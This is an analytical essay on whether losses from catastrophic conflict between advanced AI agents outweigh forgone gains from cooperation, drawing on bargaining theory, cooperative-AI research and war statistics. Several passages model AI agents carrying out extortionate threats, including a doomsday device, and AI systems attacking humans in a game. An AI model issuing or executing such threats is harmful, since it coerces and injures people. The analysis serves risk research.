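# Whether losses from catastrophic AI conflict outweigh forgone gains from cooperation

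## What the claim says and who relies on it

The asymmetry claim is that expected losses from catastrophic conflict between advanced AI agents exceed the expected value of the cooperative gains they would otherwise forgo. For example, two AI agents acting for different owners may both want the same block of computing capacity. They can make a deal, leave the capacity and each other alone, or fight. The claim compares the expected losses from fighting with the expected gains missed by not making a deal, when the agents are very powerful. Some researchers who want AI systems to cooperate accept this claim or something close to it, and so prioritize preventing the worst conflicts over the other benefits cooperation might bring.

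DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) models a negotiation between two agents, Alice and Bob. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the organisation whose documents come closest to the asymmetry claim. In the model, each agent tells the other what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents agree on a split. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob to demanding 70%, the talks fail and each agent does what it said it would, such as walking away or starting a fight. DiGiovanni intends the model to cover lawsuits, algorithmic trading, diplomacy between national AI projects and talks about who may settle which parts of space.

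Suppose two agents can divide a resource worth 10. If they leave it alone and neither trade with nor harm each other, each gets 0. This outcome is the no-interaction point. If they split the resource evenly, each gets 5, so the cooperative surplus (the value they can reach by agreement beyond the no-interaction point) is 10. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the resource and suffers damage worth 8, so each can expect 5 − 8 = −3. Together they can expect to end up 6 below the no-interaction point, which is the conflict loss. They also miss the whole surplus, a forgone gain of 10.

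In this example, the forgone gain is larger than the loss from conflict. The definitions alone don't make conflict the larger loss, so the asymmetry claim depends on an empirical assumption that losses from fights between advanced agents could be far greater than 8 a side, or that the gains forgone in missed deals would be far smaller than 10.

Conflict here means an interaction in which at least one agent harms another or destroys resources, by fighting or by carrying out a threat. It is costly conflict if it leaves every agent involved worse off than some outcome they could have agreed on. Alice and Bob's fight is costly whatever the odds. If the resource is worth d, Alice wins with probability p, and each side loses c by fighting, then Alice can expect pd − c and Bob (1 − p)d − c. If they instead divide the resource in the proportion p to 1 − p, each gets c more than they could expect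 from fighting. There is therefore always a Pareto improvement on their fight, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Capable agents might still fail to make such a change, for instance because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain.

Bob might also try a threat. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two agents in a dispute over the values of an AI system that will succeed them. One demands a 50% share no matter what. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both stick to their word, the device goes off. This is an executed threat, meaning a harm that an agent announced to extract a concession and then carried out. A threatener picks the harm because the target will hate it, whereas much of the damage in a war is a by-product of trying to win.

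That difference matters most when the target cares about others. Suppose Alice wants sentient beings to fare well. Someone could then target her values by threatening to make those beings suffer. Carrying out the threat would create disvalue, an outcome worse than one that contains nothing good or bad. On a large enough scale, it would realise an s-risk, a risk of suffering that is large relative to expected future suffering.

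### The claim at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk considered threats first. Caspar Oesterheld, then on its staff, proposed "surrogate goals" in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the idea in 2017, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A surrogate goal is something extra for an agent to care about, which it can lose without harm, so that extortionists will threaten it instead of what the agent really values. Surrogate goals have little use unless one expects extortion.

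In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk began publishing a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The preface gives three ways s-risks might arise: malevolence, accident and conflict. The Center considered conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of these. It wrote that strategic threats against altruistic values, whether from powerful AI agents or from humans with AI help, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It argued briefly that threats have endangered civilisation before, with the Cold War as the prime example, and that the potential downsides may increase significantly with transformative AI. The agenda's introduction extends the argument to bargaining in general, where the losses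 from failure may grow massively with the bargainers' capabilities.

The Center was ranking threats against other sources of suffering, not against the good that agents might fail to do together. Its 2021 overview and 2026 agenda do not make that second comparison either. The asymmetry claim is a reconstruction of roughly what would have to be true for the Center's priorities to suit someone who cares about good outcomes as well as bad ones.

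The meaning of "s-risk" has also changed. An earlier definition covered any event that would cause suffering vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. A commenter under the preface pointed out that this is easy to meet, since an intergalactic civilisation would qualify if it spent 0.01% of its resources on programs that contain suffering, such as simulations of nature or extremely realistic video games. The Center has since measured s-risks against expected future suffering, specifically the part that people can influence. This standard is harder to meet, because a catastrophe now has to be large relative to the suffering in a possibly enormous future.

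In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk published an overview of its work on multi-agent systems, which gives three reasons to worry about conflict even for readers who do not give special weight to suffering. Conflict could be a direct existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-run potential. It could make other existential risks worse. It could also waste enough resources that civilisation falls significantly short of what it might have become. After listing five things that might lead intelligent agents into conflict, the overview notes that some very smart people are unconvinced, and simply assumes for the rest of the piece that the chance of catastrophic conflict is high enough to worry about.

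Another argument in the overview would favour the same priority even without an asymmetry between losses and gains. Preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also securing everything else one wants from AI, so perhaps one should start there. The author has doubts about this too, because the best way to prevent catastrophic conflict may turn out to be work on the more general problem, and keeping misaligned systems (ones that do not pursue their designers' aims) from fighting may be harder than preventing the misalignment.

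Researchers at the Center returned to the subject in 2022, asking when technical work on conflict between AGIs (AI systems whose general abilities at least match people's) would make any difference. Their examples ranged from a "flash war" between AI systems to a war between civilisations. They assumed that expected losses from such events were large enough to be worth thinking about, and said they would not argue for this. That assumption is weaker than the claim that the losses outweigh all the gains from cooperation.

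Later documents mostly assume the stakes without arguing for them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) opens with the remark that failed bargaining can have catastrophic consequences, including great power conflicts and AI flash wars, then moves on to the game theory. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda for the Center still aims to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. In its simplest illustration, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand during that delay, and together they would then be demanding more than the whole resource.

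The agenda's proposed remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni concedes that advanced AIs will probably adopt such improvements on their own. The case for working on them anyway is that this is not overwhelmingly likely and that the conflicts have "large stakes". That case depends heavily on the size of the stakes, which the agenda does not estimate.

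The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page still describes the 2020 agenda as influential on current priorities. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* calls safe Pareto improvements one of the most robust levers against catastrophic AI conflict, but adds that very limited staff capacity is holding the work back. The Center has decided to narrow its other main line of research, on the personalities that AI models acquire in training, to malevolent personalities.

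### The wider field of cooperative AI

Most researchers who study cooperation between AI systems did not start from s-risks. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set the field the aim of helping individuals, both human and machine, improve their joint welfare. The paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation, according to a summary of the same title from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper defines a cooperative opportunity as any situation in which agents may be able to achieve joint gains or avoid joint losses, so the term covers both peace and commerce.

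Their examples mix losses from conflict with forgone gains from cooperation. Their list of global problems with stakes in the trillions of dollars or millions of lives includes disarmament and avoiding nuclear war alongside climate change, global commerce and pandemic preparedness. They focus on pandemics, which can do harm without anyone attacking anyone. COVID-19 killed millions and did tens of trillions of dollars in economic damage, and the world still struggles to prepare for the next pandemic, partly because countries cannot agree on who should pay for vaccines and disease surveillance or rely on one another to share supplies in a crisis.

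Dafoe and colleagues worry about coercion. Understanding an opponent's weak points helps a blackmailer as much as a partner, and a credible commitment (one that binds future behaviour in a way others can verify and rely on) can back a threat as well as a promise. Still, their working hypothesis is that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skills do more good than harm. One of their arguments is that coercive skills tend to cancel out when everybody has them, as when two chess players both take lessons, while cooperative skills add up. They grant that this argument works best for coercion that only redistributes wealth. For destructive coercion they rely on deterrence, and point out that the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons arrived. This will not do much to reassure someone who accepts the asymmetry claim, since deterrence can hold for decades and a single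 failure can still cause immense losses.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways groups of AI agents can go wrong into three types. It was the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating.

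*Conflict* is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. In these cases, greater capability may make things worse, because the agents' own goals work against the outcome that would be best for the group. The definition is very broad. It covers any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient, that is, any outcome where at least one agent could have done better without leaving another worse off. This includes war and overfishing. One of the examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

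*Collusion* is cooperation that people outside the group do not want, as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. The agents' gains can be other people's losses, so forgoing those gains is not always bad.

The second category is too broad for the asymmetry claim. If Alice and Bob both leave the resource alone, they have missed a deal that both would have preferred, and Hammond and colleagues would call that conflict. Forgone gains from cooperation would then count as conflict too, and there would be nothing to compare. The claim therefore needs the narrower sense of "conflict", in which somebody gets hurt or something gets destroyed.

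### Five premises

Spelled out, the case for the asymmetry claim needs something like the following.

1. Losses from conflict between advanced AI agents can be vast.
2. Executed threats can push value below zero, so that the outcome is worse than the loss of everything good.
3. Harm of that kind weighs at least as much as a comparable amount of good.
4. The gains that agents forgo when they fail to cooperate are modest by comparison.
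5. Catastrophic conflict is likely enough to matter.

The argument does not need the premises about threats if its other premises are strong. Suppose a war would destroy everything of value and missed deals would certainly forfeit 2% of it. The expected loss from war is then greater if the chance of war is above 2%, regardless of how bad suffering is. But if missed deals would forfeit 40%, the expected loss from war is greater only if war is very probable or its results are far worse than the loss of everything of value. The argument then starts to depend on the premises about threats and the weight of harm.

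Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have put most of their effort into premise 5. They have described causes of conflict that greater intelligence might not remove, asked under what conditions capable agents would fail to avoid costly conflict, and shown how agents that would both prefer a deal could make incompatible commitments. This work explains how catastrophic conflict could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is, as the Center said in 2021. For premise 1, the researchers suggest that losses grow with capabilities, but otherwise they assume the premise.

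Premise 2 has some support from a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, who did not share the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities. In a comment under the Center's preface, the reviewer argued that an amoral AI would have no particular reason to prefer human suffering to human absence, and that conflict and carried-out threats were therefore the most plausible causes of suffering on the largest scale. The reviewer thought this settled little for people who consider s-risks worse than extinction but not overwhelmingly worse. For them, an AI that simply does not care about humans seemed both the more likely failure and the one more open to technical work.

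That disagreement is as much about premise 3 as about likelihoods, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has not tried to persuade anyone of a particular answer. It works from a concern with suffering and offers other reasons to readers who don't share that concern. In 2021 it accepted that avoiding catastrophic conflict is more clearly important on views that focus on preventing the worst outcomes than on more common views about the long-run future.

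Premise 4 has hardly any defence. The 2020 agenda even mentions evidence against it, noting that better ways to make credible commitments, such as enforceable contracts, seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade. Hammond and colleagues don't support it either, since they say they almost entirely neglect the upsides of multi-agent systems. The trillions of dollars in Dafoe and colleagues' list look more promising, but the list includes the avoidance of nuclear war, which belongs with the losses from conflict.

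## Measuring conflict losses and forgone gains on one scale

To compare a war with a missed deal, an evaluator must value three outcomes: the best agreement the agents could reach (b), the no-interaction point (n) and the conflict outcome (c). The forgone gain is G = b − n and the conflict loss is L = n − c. In Alice and Bob's dispute over a resource worth 10, an evaluator who adds up their payoffs gets b = 10, n = 0 and c = −6, so G is 10 and L is 6.

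The frequency of each failure matters as much as its size. Let p be the probability that the agents fight (and no longer the probability that Alice wins), and let q be the probability that they stay at peace but miss the deal. The asymmetry claim is then

pL > qG.

Conflict losses outweigh forgone gains when p/q, the ratio of conflicts to peaceful missed deals, is above the break-even point G/L. For Alice and Bob, the break-even point is 10/6, so fights would have to be more than about 1.7 times as common as missed deals.

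Setting b at 1 makes it easier to see what drives the ratio.

| No-interaction point (n) | Conflict outcome (c) | Forgone gain (G) | Conflict loss (L) | Break-even p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −100 | 0.5 | 100.5 | about 1/200 |

If a war destroys everything of value (c = 0) and agents can achieve 90% of the possible value without cooperating (n = 0.9), conflict is the bigger problem as long as there is more than one war for every nine missed deals. If half of the possible value depends on cooperation, conflict is the bigger problem only if wars are more common than missed deals. With the same gains from cooperation but c at −100, one war for every 200 missed deals is enough. Even if agents could achieve nothing apart (n = 0), that threshold would rise only to one war for every 100 missed deals. Whether threats could push c anywhere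 near −100 is a separate question.

The choice of units doesn't affect G/L. Multiplying all three values by ten, or adding 50 to each, leaves the ratio unchanged, so the evaluator only has to judge how far apart the outcomes are.

Agents who fight also miss the deal, so they end up b − c = L + G below the best agreement. Whenever L is above zero, this is more than G, so one conflict is worse than one missed deal over the same stakes. A sceptic about the asymmetry claim can accept this, because the disagreement is about how much worse and how much rarer conflicts are than missed deals.

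The value of preventing a conflict also depends on what happens instead. It is L if the two agents walk away from each other and L + G if they sign the deal. If they sign, the comparison is between p(L + G) and qG, which lowers the break-even ratio from G/L to G/(L + G). In the table's examples, the ratio falls from 1/9 to 1/10, from 1 to 1/2, and from 1/201 to 1/202. This difference is large unless conflict losses are much larger than the gains from cooperation.

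These figures assume that wars and missed deals have the same stakes, which is unlikely. If n = 0.5 and c = 0, but agents only fight over stakes 20 times as large as those of a typical missed deal, the break-even ratio drops from 1 to 1/20. Simply counting fights and failed talks would then be misleading.

### The bargaining range

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives political scientists' standard model of what a war wastes. It treats war as a lottery over something the two sides could have divided peacefully, with losses to both from fighting. Suppose Alice and Bob dispute a prize worth 100, Alice would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. Alice's expected payoff from war is 60 − 15 = 45, and Bob's is 40 − 15 = 25.

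Alice should refuse any share below 45. Bob should refuse any share below 25, which means any split that gives Alice more than 75. The bargaining range is therefore every split that gives Alice between 45 and 75, since both of them would prefer these to war. They would have 70 between them after a war and 100 after a deal, so the surplus from a deal is 30, the same amount they would lose by fighting.

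More generally, if Alice wins with probability w, and fighting causes losses equal to a fraction x of the prize for her and y for Bob, the range runs from w − x to w + y. Its width is x + y, whatever the odds. If Alice's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range shifts to 65–95 but is still 30 wide.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ. Neither side can be risk-seeking about the outcome. And they must be able to divide the prize or compensate each other with side payments.

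Fearon also measured the costs of war relative to what each side could gain from winning. Two states with little to win from each other would have high costs in the model even if a war between them did little damage. A bargaining range of 0.3 could therefore correspond to a skirmish or a world war, and an evaluator has to convert it into a common unit before comparing it with anything else.

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a peaceful alternative exists even when the prize is indivisible. Each side would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, because both would avoid the losses from fighting. Clifton (2020) applied this idea to simulated conflict in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. In his example, two countries want the same territory, and both trust a war simulator in which one of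 them wins a certain percentage of the runs. They could run the simulator once and give the territory to the winner. With the numbers above, Alice would expect 60 instead of 45, and Bob 40 instead of 25.

The loser could still start a real war afterwards. Powell compared the problem to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but helps little if the loser can go to court anyway. Obstacles like this are the usual explanation for why rational agents fight despite the surplus.

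The source of the surplus from a deal complicates the asymmetry claim. Powell pointed out that if one side offers the other the least it will accept, the side making the offer gains, compared with fighting, exactly what fighting would have destroyed. In the example, Bob could offer Alice 45 and keep 55, which is 30 more than he could expect from a war. Those 30 units are both a loss from conflict that Alice and Bob avoided and a gain from cooperation, since they got them by making a deal.

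### Choosing the baseline

In this example, the difference between the best agreement and war is b − c = 30. The position of the no-interaction point, n, only determines how much of that difference is called a forgone gain and how much a conflict loss.

Suppose an evaluator treats war as the baseline, so that n = 70. Then G is 30 and L is 0, so the whole shortfall from war counts as a forgone gain. If Alice and Bob already hold half the prize each and would keep it without a deal, n is 100. Then G is 0 and L is 30, so the whole shortfall counts as a loss. If the prize would go unused unless they made a deal or fought, n is 0. Then G is 100 and L is −70, so war is better than leaving each other alone, because someone gets the prize.

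As the baseline n rises from c to b, the break-even ratio falls from infinity to zero, so anyone who can choose the baseline freely can get any answer they want.

Researchers choose different reference points, usually for good reasons. In bargaining theory, the usual one is the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a "Costly War" game in which two countries negotiate over a territory worth 100. If talks fail, they fight a war in which each loses 50. The paper proposes that both countries agree to replace war with a milder outcome if talks fail, then bargain exactly as they would have before. Because agents can change the disagreement point in this way, an evaluator needs a baseline that stays fixed when they do. Otherwise, the calculation would leave out the benefit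 of replacing war with something milder.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) sets zero at the result of playing the original game with no safe Pareto improvement. This is a sensible way to measure how much the improvement adds. But the zero point includes any conflict the original game would have led to, so it can't also serve as the no-interaction point.

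The disagreement point also affects how agents divide the gains. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes two well-known rules for choosing an agreement, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which both start from what each party would get without an agreement. Both rules give Alice 60 and Bob 40 if the two would otherwise fight, but 50 each if they would otherwise get nothing, so Bob gets 10 more in the second case even though the total is still 100.

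*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) separates the two kinds of baseline. Its no-interaction baseline for humans is what they had before the AI existed. If bargaining with the AI then fails, they lose some fraction of this through conflict. The AI's baseline is what it could achieve with all the resources and no human contribution. The paper uses these baselines to decide whether each party benefits from the relationship, and they are reasonable for that purpose. But they would not work as a single n. Humans have all the resources in one baseline and the AI has all of them in the other, so adding the two would give the value of a world that could not exist.

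The Center's 2020 agenda avoids the problem by grouping war, coercion and other wasteful interactions as "cooperation failures". Two of Clifton's example games show how this grouping hides the difference between a conflict loss and a forgone gain. In Stag Hunt, two players get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both go their own way. In Chicken, they get 0 each if they both swerve and −10 each if they both drive straight. Going your own way in Stag Hunt looks like having no interaction, so the failure is a forgone gain of 4 in total, with no conflict loss. The crash in Chicken is a conflict loss of 20 in total, with no forgone gain if staying at home is also worth 0. Both failures are "mutual defection", and readers can't tell from the payoffs alone which kind of failure each one is.

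The least arbitrary choice for n is probably what would actually happen if the agents neither traded nor fought, given who holds what at the time. We could in principle find this out. With this choice, the asymmetry claim is more plausible in some disputes than in others. If two AI systems might fight over data centres that are already running, most of the value already exists without any new agreement, and a war would mainly destroy it. If they are negotiating over unclaimed resources in space that neither would use without a deal, n is low and most of the value is a potential gain from cooperation.

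Even in small experiments, the average score depends on the value assigned to failing to reach a deal. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes 1,359 runs that test how 18 AI models handle conflict. Agents that held firm reached a deal in 76% of cases, and those deals got 90% of the best possible joint score. If no deal counts as zero, their average is about 68%. If a team without a deal could still get half the points by working separately, their average would be about 80%.

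The test's main score gives the most credit for reaching the best deal, less for holding firm without getting it, and none for giving in. When the researchers counted runs without a deal as zero, models with higher main scores tended to earn fewer joint points (a correlation of −0.55). So the value assigned to having no deal can affect which models appear to handle conflict well, and how well they appear to handle it.

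### Whose values count

A conflict can harm one party and benefit another. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model humans and AI systems as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing.

The outcome in which both sides ignore each other is a natural no-interaction point. Relative to it, a mutual attack reduces the total payoff by 4,000. A one-sided attack reduces it by 1,000, because the victim loses 3,000 and the attacker gains 2,000. The attacker would therefore not count a one-sided attack as a conflict loss.

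Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that trade can make peace worth more to both sides than ignoring each other. If trade raised the payoffs to 4,000 each, the forgone gain would be 2,000 in total, and the break-even ratio against mutual attack would be 1/2. If trade raised them to 7,000 each, the ratio would be 2.

But Salib and Goldstein say that their exact numbers don't matter, because their argument that both sides would attack depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes. The asymmetry claim depends on how far apart the payoffs are, which a ranking doesn't show. Payoffs that researchers picked to get the ranking right are therefore poor evidence for or against that claim.

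An agent's values can also differ from those of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Surrogate goals deliberately create such a difference. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work.

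If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, the agent suffers the full loss by its own standards, but Bob loses nothing. An evaluator who used the agent's values would find the same conflict loss as before and conclude that the surrogate goal had achieved nothing, even though it removed Bob's entire loss.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Fine-tuning the model on suitable responses worked much better than simply instructing it. So did having the model detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation, with a separate prompt for each step. Developers can therefore already build agents that mind different things from their principals, at least roughly.

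An impartial observer would have to include people outside the negotiation. Bystanders can suffer in a war, which makes L larger than the agents' own losses. They can also lose from a deal, as when pricing algorithms collude at customers' expense, which makes G smaller. The observer must also decide whether an AI system's success has value in itself. If it doesn't, a one-sided attack by AI in Salib and Goldstein's game leaves nothing of value, and whatever the AI would have gained from trade doesn't count either.

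### Adding up across agents

Most of the examples so far add different agents' payoffs together, which is harder to justify than it looks. An agent's choices under risk can show how much worse it thinks war is than peace, relative to how much better it thinks a deal is, but not whether one unit on Alice's scale is worth the same as one unit on Bob's.

Suppose Alice would gain 8 from a deal and lose 2 in a conflict, while Bob would gain 2 from the deal and lose 10 in the conflict. The total gain G is 10 and the total loss L is 12, so the break-even ratio is about 0.8. Weighting their units differently changes this ratio without changing how either agent behaves. If each of Bob's units should count for ten of Alice's, G is 28 and L is 102, and the ratio falls to about 0.3. If each of Alice's units should count for ten of Bob's, the ratio rises to about 2.7.

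A total also doesn't show who bears the loss, which matters most when one side is much stronger. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human levels of power. He leaves out far stronger systems because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, as when people step on anthills. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold half of something worth 100, Alice is almost certain to win a war, and fighting would destroy 1 of the 100. Measured by the total, the war would be minor, because their combined holdings would only fall to 99, but Bob would lose nearly everything.

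*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared how people, language models and agents programmed to maximise their surplus played the same trading game, and found that similar total surpluses could also hide differences in behaviour. The programmed agents often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most of what they were offered. An evaluator who wants to know which of these agents might end up in conflict would need to look at their behaviour as well as the total.

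Instead of adding up the parties' payoffs, one can judge an outcome by how the worst-off party does, or by multiplying together each party's gain over its lowest possible payoff. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two measures with addition across 1,535 AI risk scenarios written as two-player games. The same outcome scored best on all three measures in 90% of scenarios, and the only exceptions were games of Chicken. In those games, the payoffs often add up to the same total whether both players swerve or only one does. In Clifton's version, for instance, the payoffs are 0 and 0 if both swerve, and −1 and 1 if only one does.

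The measures agree on which outcome is best, but the asymmetry claim also depends on how bad the other outcomes are, and the measures can differ widely on that. In Salib and Goldstein's game, adding the two parties' payoffs makes mutual attack the worst outcome, with a total of 2,000 compared with 5,000 for a one-sided attack. If outcomes are ranked by the payoff of the worst-off party, the one-sided attack is worse, because the victim gets nothing.

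The break-even ratio of one-sided attacks to missed deals also depends on how the two sides' payoffs are combined. If trade would give each side 4,000, adding the payoffs gives a forgone gain of 2,000 per missed deal and a loss of 1,000 per attack, so attacks would have to be twice as common as missed deals for total losses to equal total forgone gains. If only the worst-off party's payoff counts, the forgone gain is 1,000 and the loss is 3,000, so one attack for every three missed deals would be enough.

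## How much a war between advanced AI agents could destroy

If the best agreement is worth 1, a war that only destroys things can at worst reduce the conflict outcome c to zero, where nothing of value is left. The outcome can be negative only if agents also create harm on purpose. Without such harm, the conflict loss L can be no larger than n, the value the agents would have had by leaving each other alone. If a war destroys a fraction d of that value, L is d × n, and the break-even ratio of wars to missed deals is (1 − n)/(d × n).

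Suppose agents can achieve half of the possible value without cooperating. If a typical war destroys a tenth of that half, wars are the bigger problem only when they are more than ten times as common as missed deals. Defending the asymmetry claim without relying on threats therefore requires showing either that wars would be very destructive or that the gains from cooperation would be small.

### Four kinds of loss

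The most obvious loss is what the fighting itself destroys, though estimates of it depend heavily on which wars are included. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 years of data on 60 countries. It finds that a war of average intensity is associated with a fall in output of close to 10% in the economy where the fighting takes place, along with sharp falls in the capital stock and productivity. An earlier working paper by Federle and colleagues on large interstate wars put the typical fall in output at 30%. The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Conflicts and Recovery* (2026) uses a much broader definition, counting any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. On that definition, output falls by about 7% over five years, according to Business Recorder's *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds* (2026).

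Fighting also diverts resources to arms. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) looks at periods when governments sharply raised defence spending. Budget deficits worsened by about 2.6% of GDP in those periods. In wartime, public debt rose by about 14 percentage points and social spending fell. Most of this loss doesn't show up in GDP, because GDP includes weapons production and rises by roughly as much as the extra spending.

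Peacetime arms are harder to classify. Wary agents would probably arm themselves even if they never traded or fought. That spending already lowers n, so disarmament counts as a gain from cooperation. Only the extra arms that a war requires add to the conflict loss.

Bystanders bear a third kind of loss. *The Price of War* finds economic damage in countries that stay out of the fighting but trade with the war zone or border it. *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*, which covers 193 countries from 1990 to 2017, reports average civilian death rates per 100,000 people of 962 in countries without conflict, 1,233 in those with minor conflicts and 1,355 in those at war. Much of the gap between the first two groups must have other causes, such as poverty, since minor conflicts averaged only 2 battle deaths per 100,000. Comparing minor conflicts with wars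 is more informative. Countries at war averaged about 53 more battle deaths and 122 more civilian deaths per 100,000, or a little over two additional civilian deaths for each additional battle death.

Finally, a war could cause extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Suppose an ordinary world war cuts global output by 10% for ten years, which adds up to one year's output. If civilisation would otherwise have lasted another 1,000 years at the same level of output, the loss from extinction would be 1,000 times as large. Even if only one such war in 1,000 ended in extinction, extinction would account for about half of the expected loss.

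### How large wars get

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected data on 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Their middle estimates of the death tolls for four of the worst are as follows.

| Conflict | Deaths | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 202 million | 19% |
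| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 5% |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 million | 1.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 million | 2.3 billion | 3% |

The older figures are unreliable. Death toll estimates for the An Lushan rebellion range from 8 million to 36 million, and historians long relied on tax censuses whose counts may have fallen partly because there were fewer tax collectors. The Three Kingdoms period lasted sixty years, long enough for births to replace many of the dead. Still, no war on record has killed as much as a fifth of humanity.

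The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist who studied the statistics of war in the mid-20th century, argued that war sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset tested this on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found that those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths fit the law well, with α at 1.53.

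With that exponent, the chance that a war exceeds a given death toll falls by a factor of only about 3.4 each time the toll rises tenfold. Each tenfold step up therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step below. If the power law held at every size, the average would be infinite. In any real sample, the average depends mostly on the largest war. In Clauset's data on 95 wars, the Second World War alone adds 175,000 deaths to the average, about 22 times the median war's death toll.

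The true average can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb first scaled each conflict's death toll to today's population. To account for the upper limit, they then stretched the scale of deaths so that the whole world population sat at infinity, fitted the tail of the distribution on that scale, and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, the recorded average was 17.7 million, but they estimated the true average at 36.9 million. The average toll of past wars is probably lower than the expected toll of the next one, because the worst possible wars are too rare to have happened yet.

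Clauset also simulated wars from the same distribution and estimated a 43% chance per century of another war at least as large as the Second World War. He found no statistical evidence that this risk has fallen since 1945. The relative peace since then would have to last roughly another hundred years before it could be distinguished from chance.

### Whether the largest wars could end in extinction

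Clare and Martin's *How bad could a war get?* extrapolates the power law to extinction-level wars. It uses a curve fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, which gives any war a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, that implies about a 1.2% chance of an extinction-level war by 2100.

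They had doubts about the method, because only two of the studies they reviewed checked whether other curves fit the data, and both found that other curves fit well too. *Can a war cause human extinction?* (2023), a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted about a hundred types of distribution to the deadliest years since 1816. Its preferred estimate of the annual risk was about 6 in 100 trillion, roughly nine orders of magnitude lower than Clare's. But the estimate depended heavily on the choice of curve, ranging from zero to 15.7% among the 102 distributions that fit best. Clauset, whom the author consulted, replied that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". The author still thought the exercise was worth doing, but conceded that the estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

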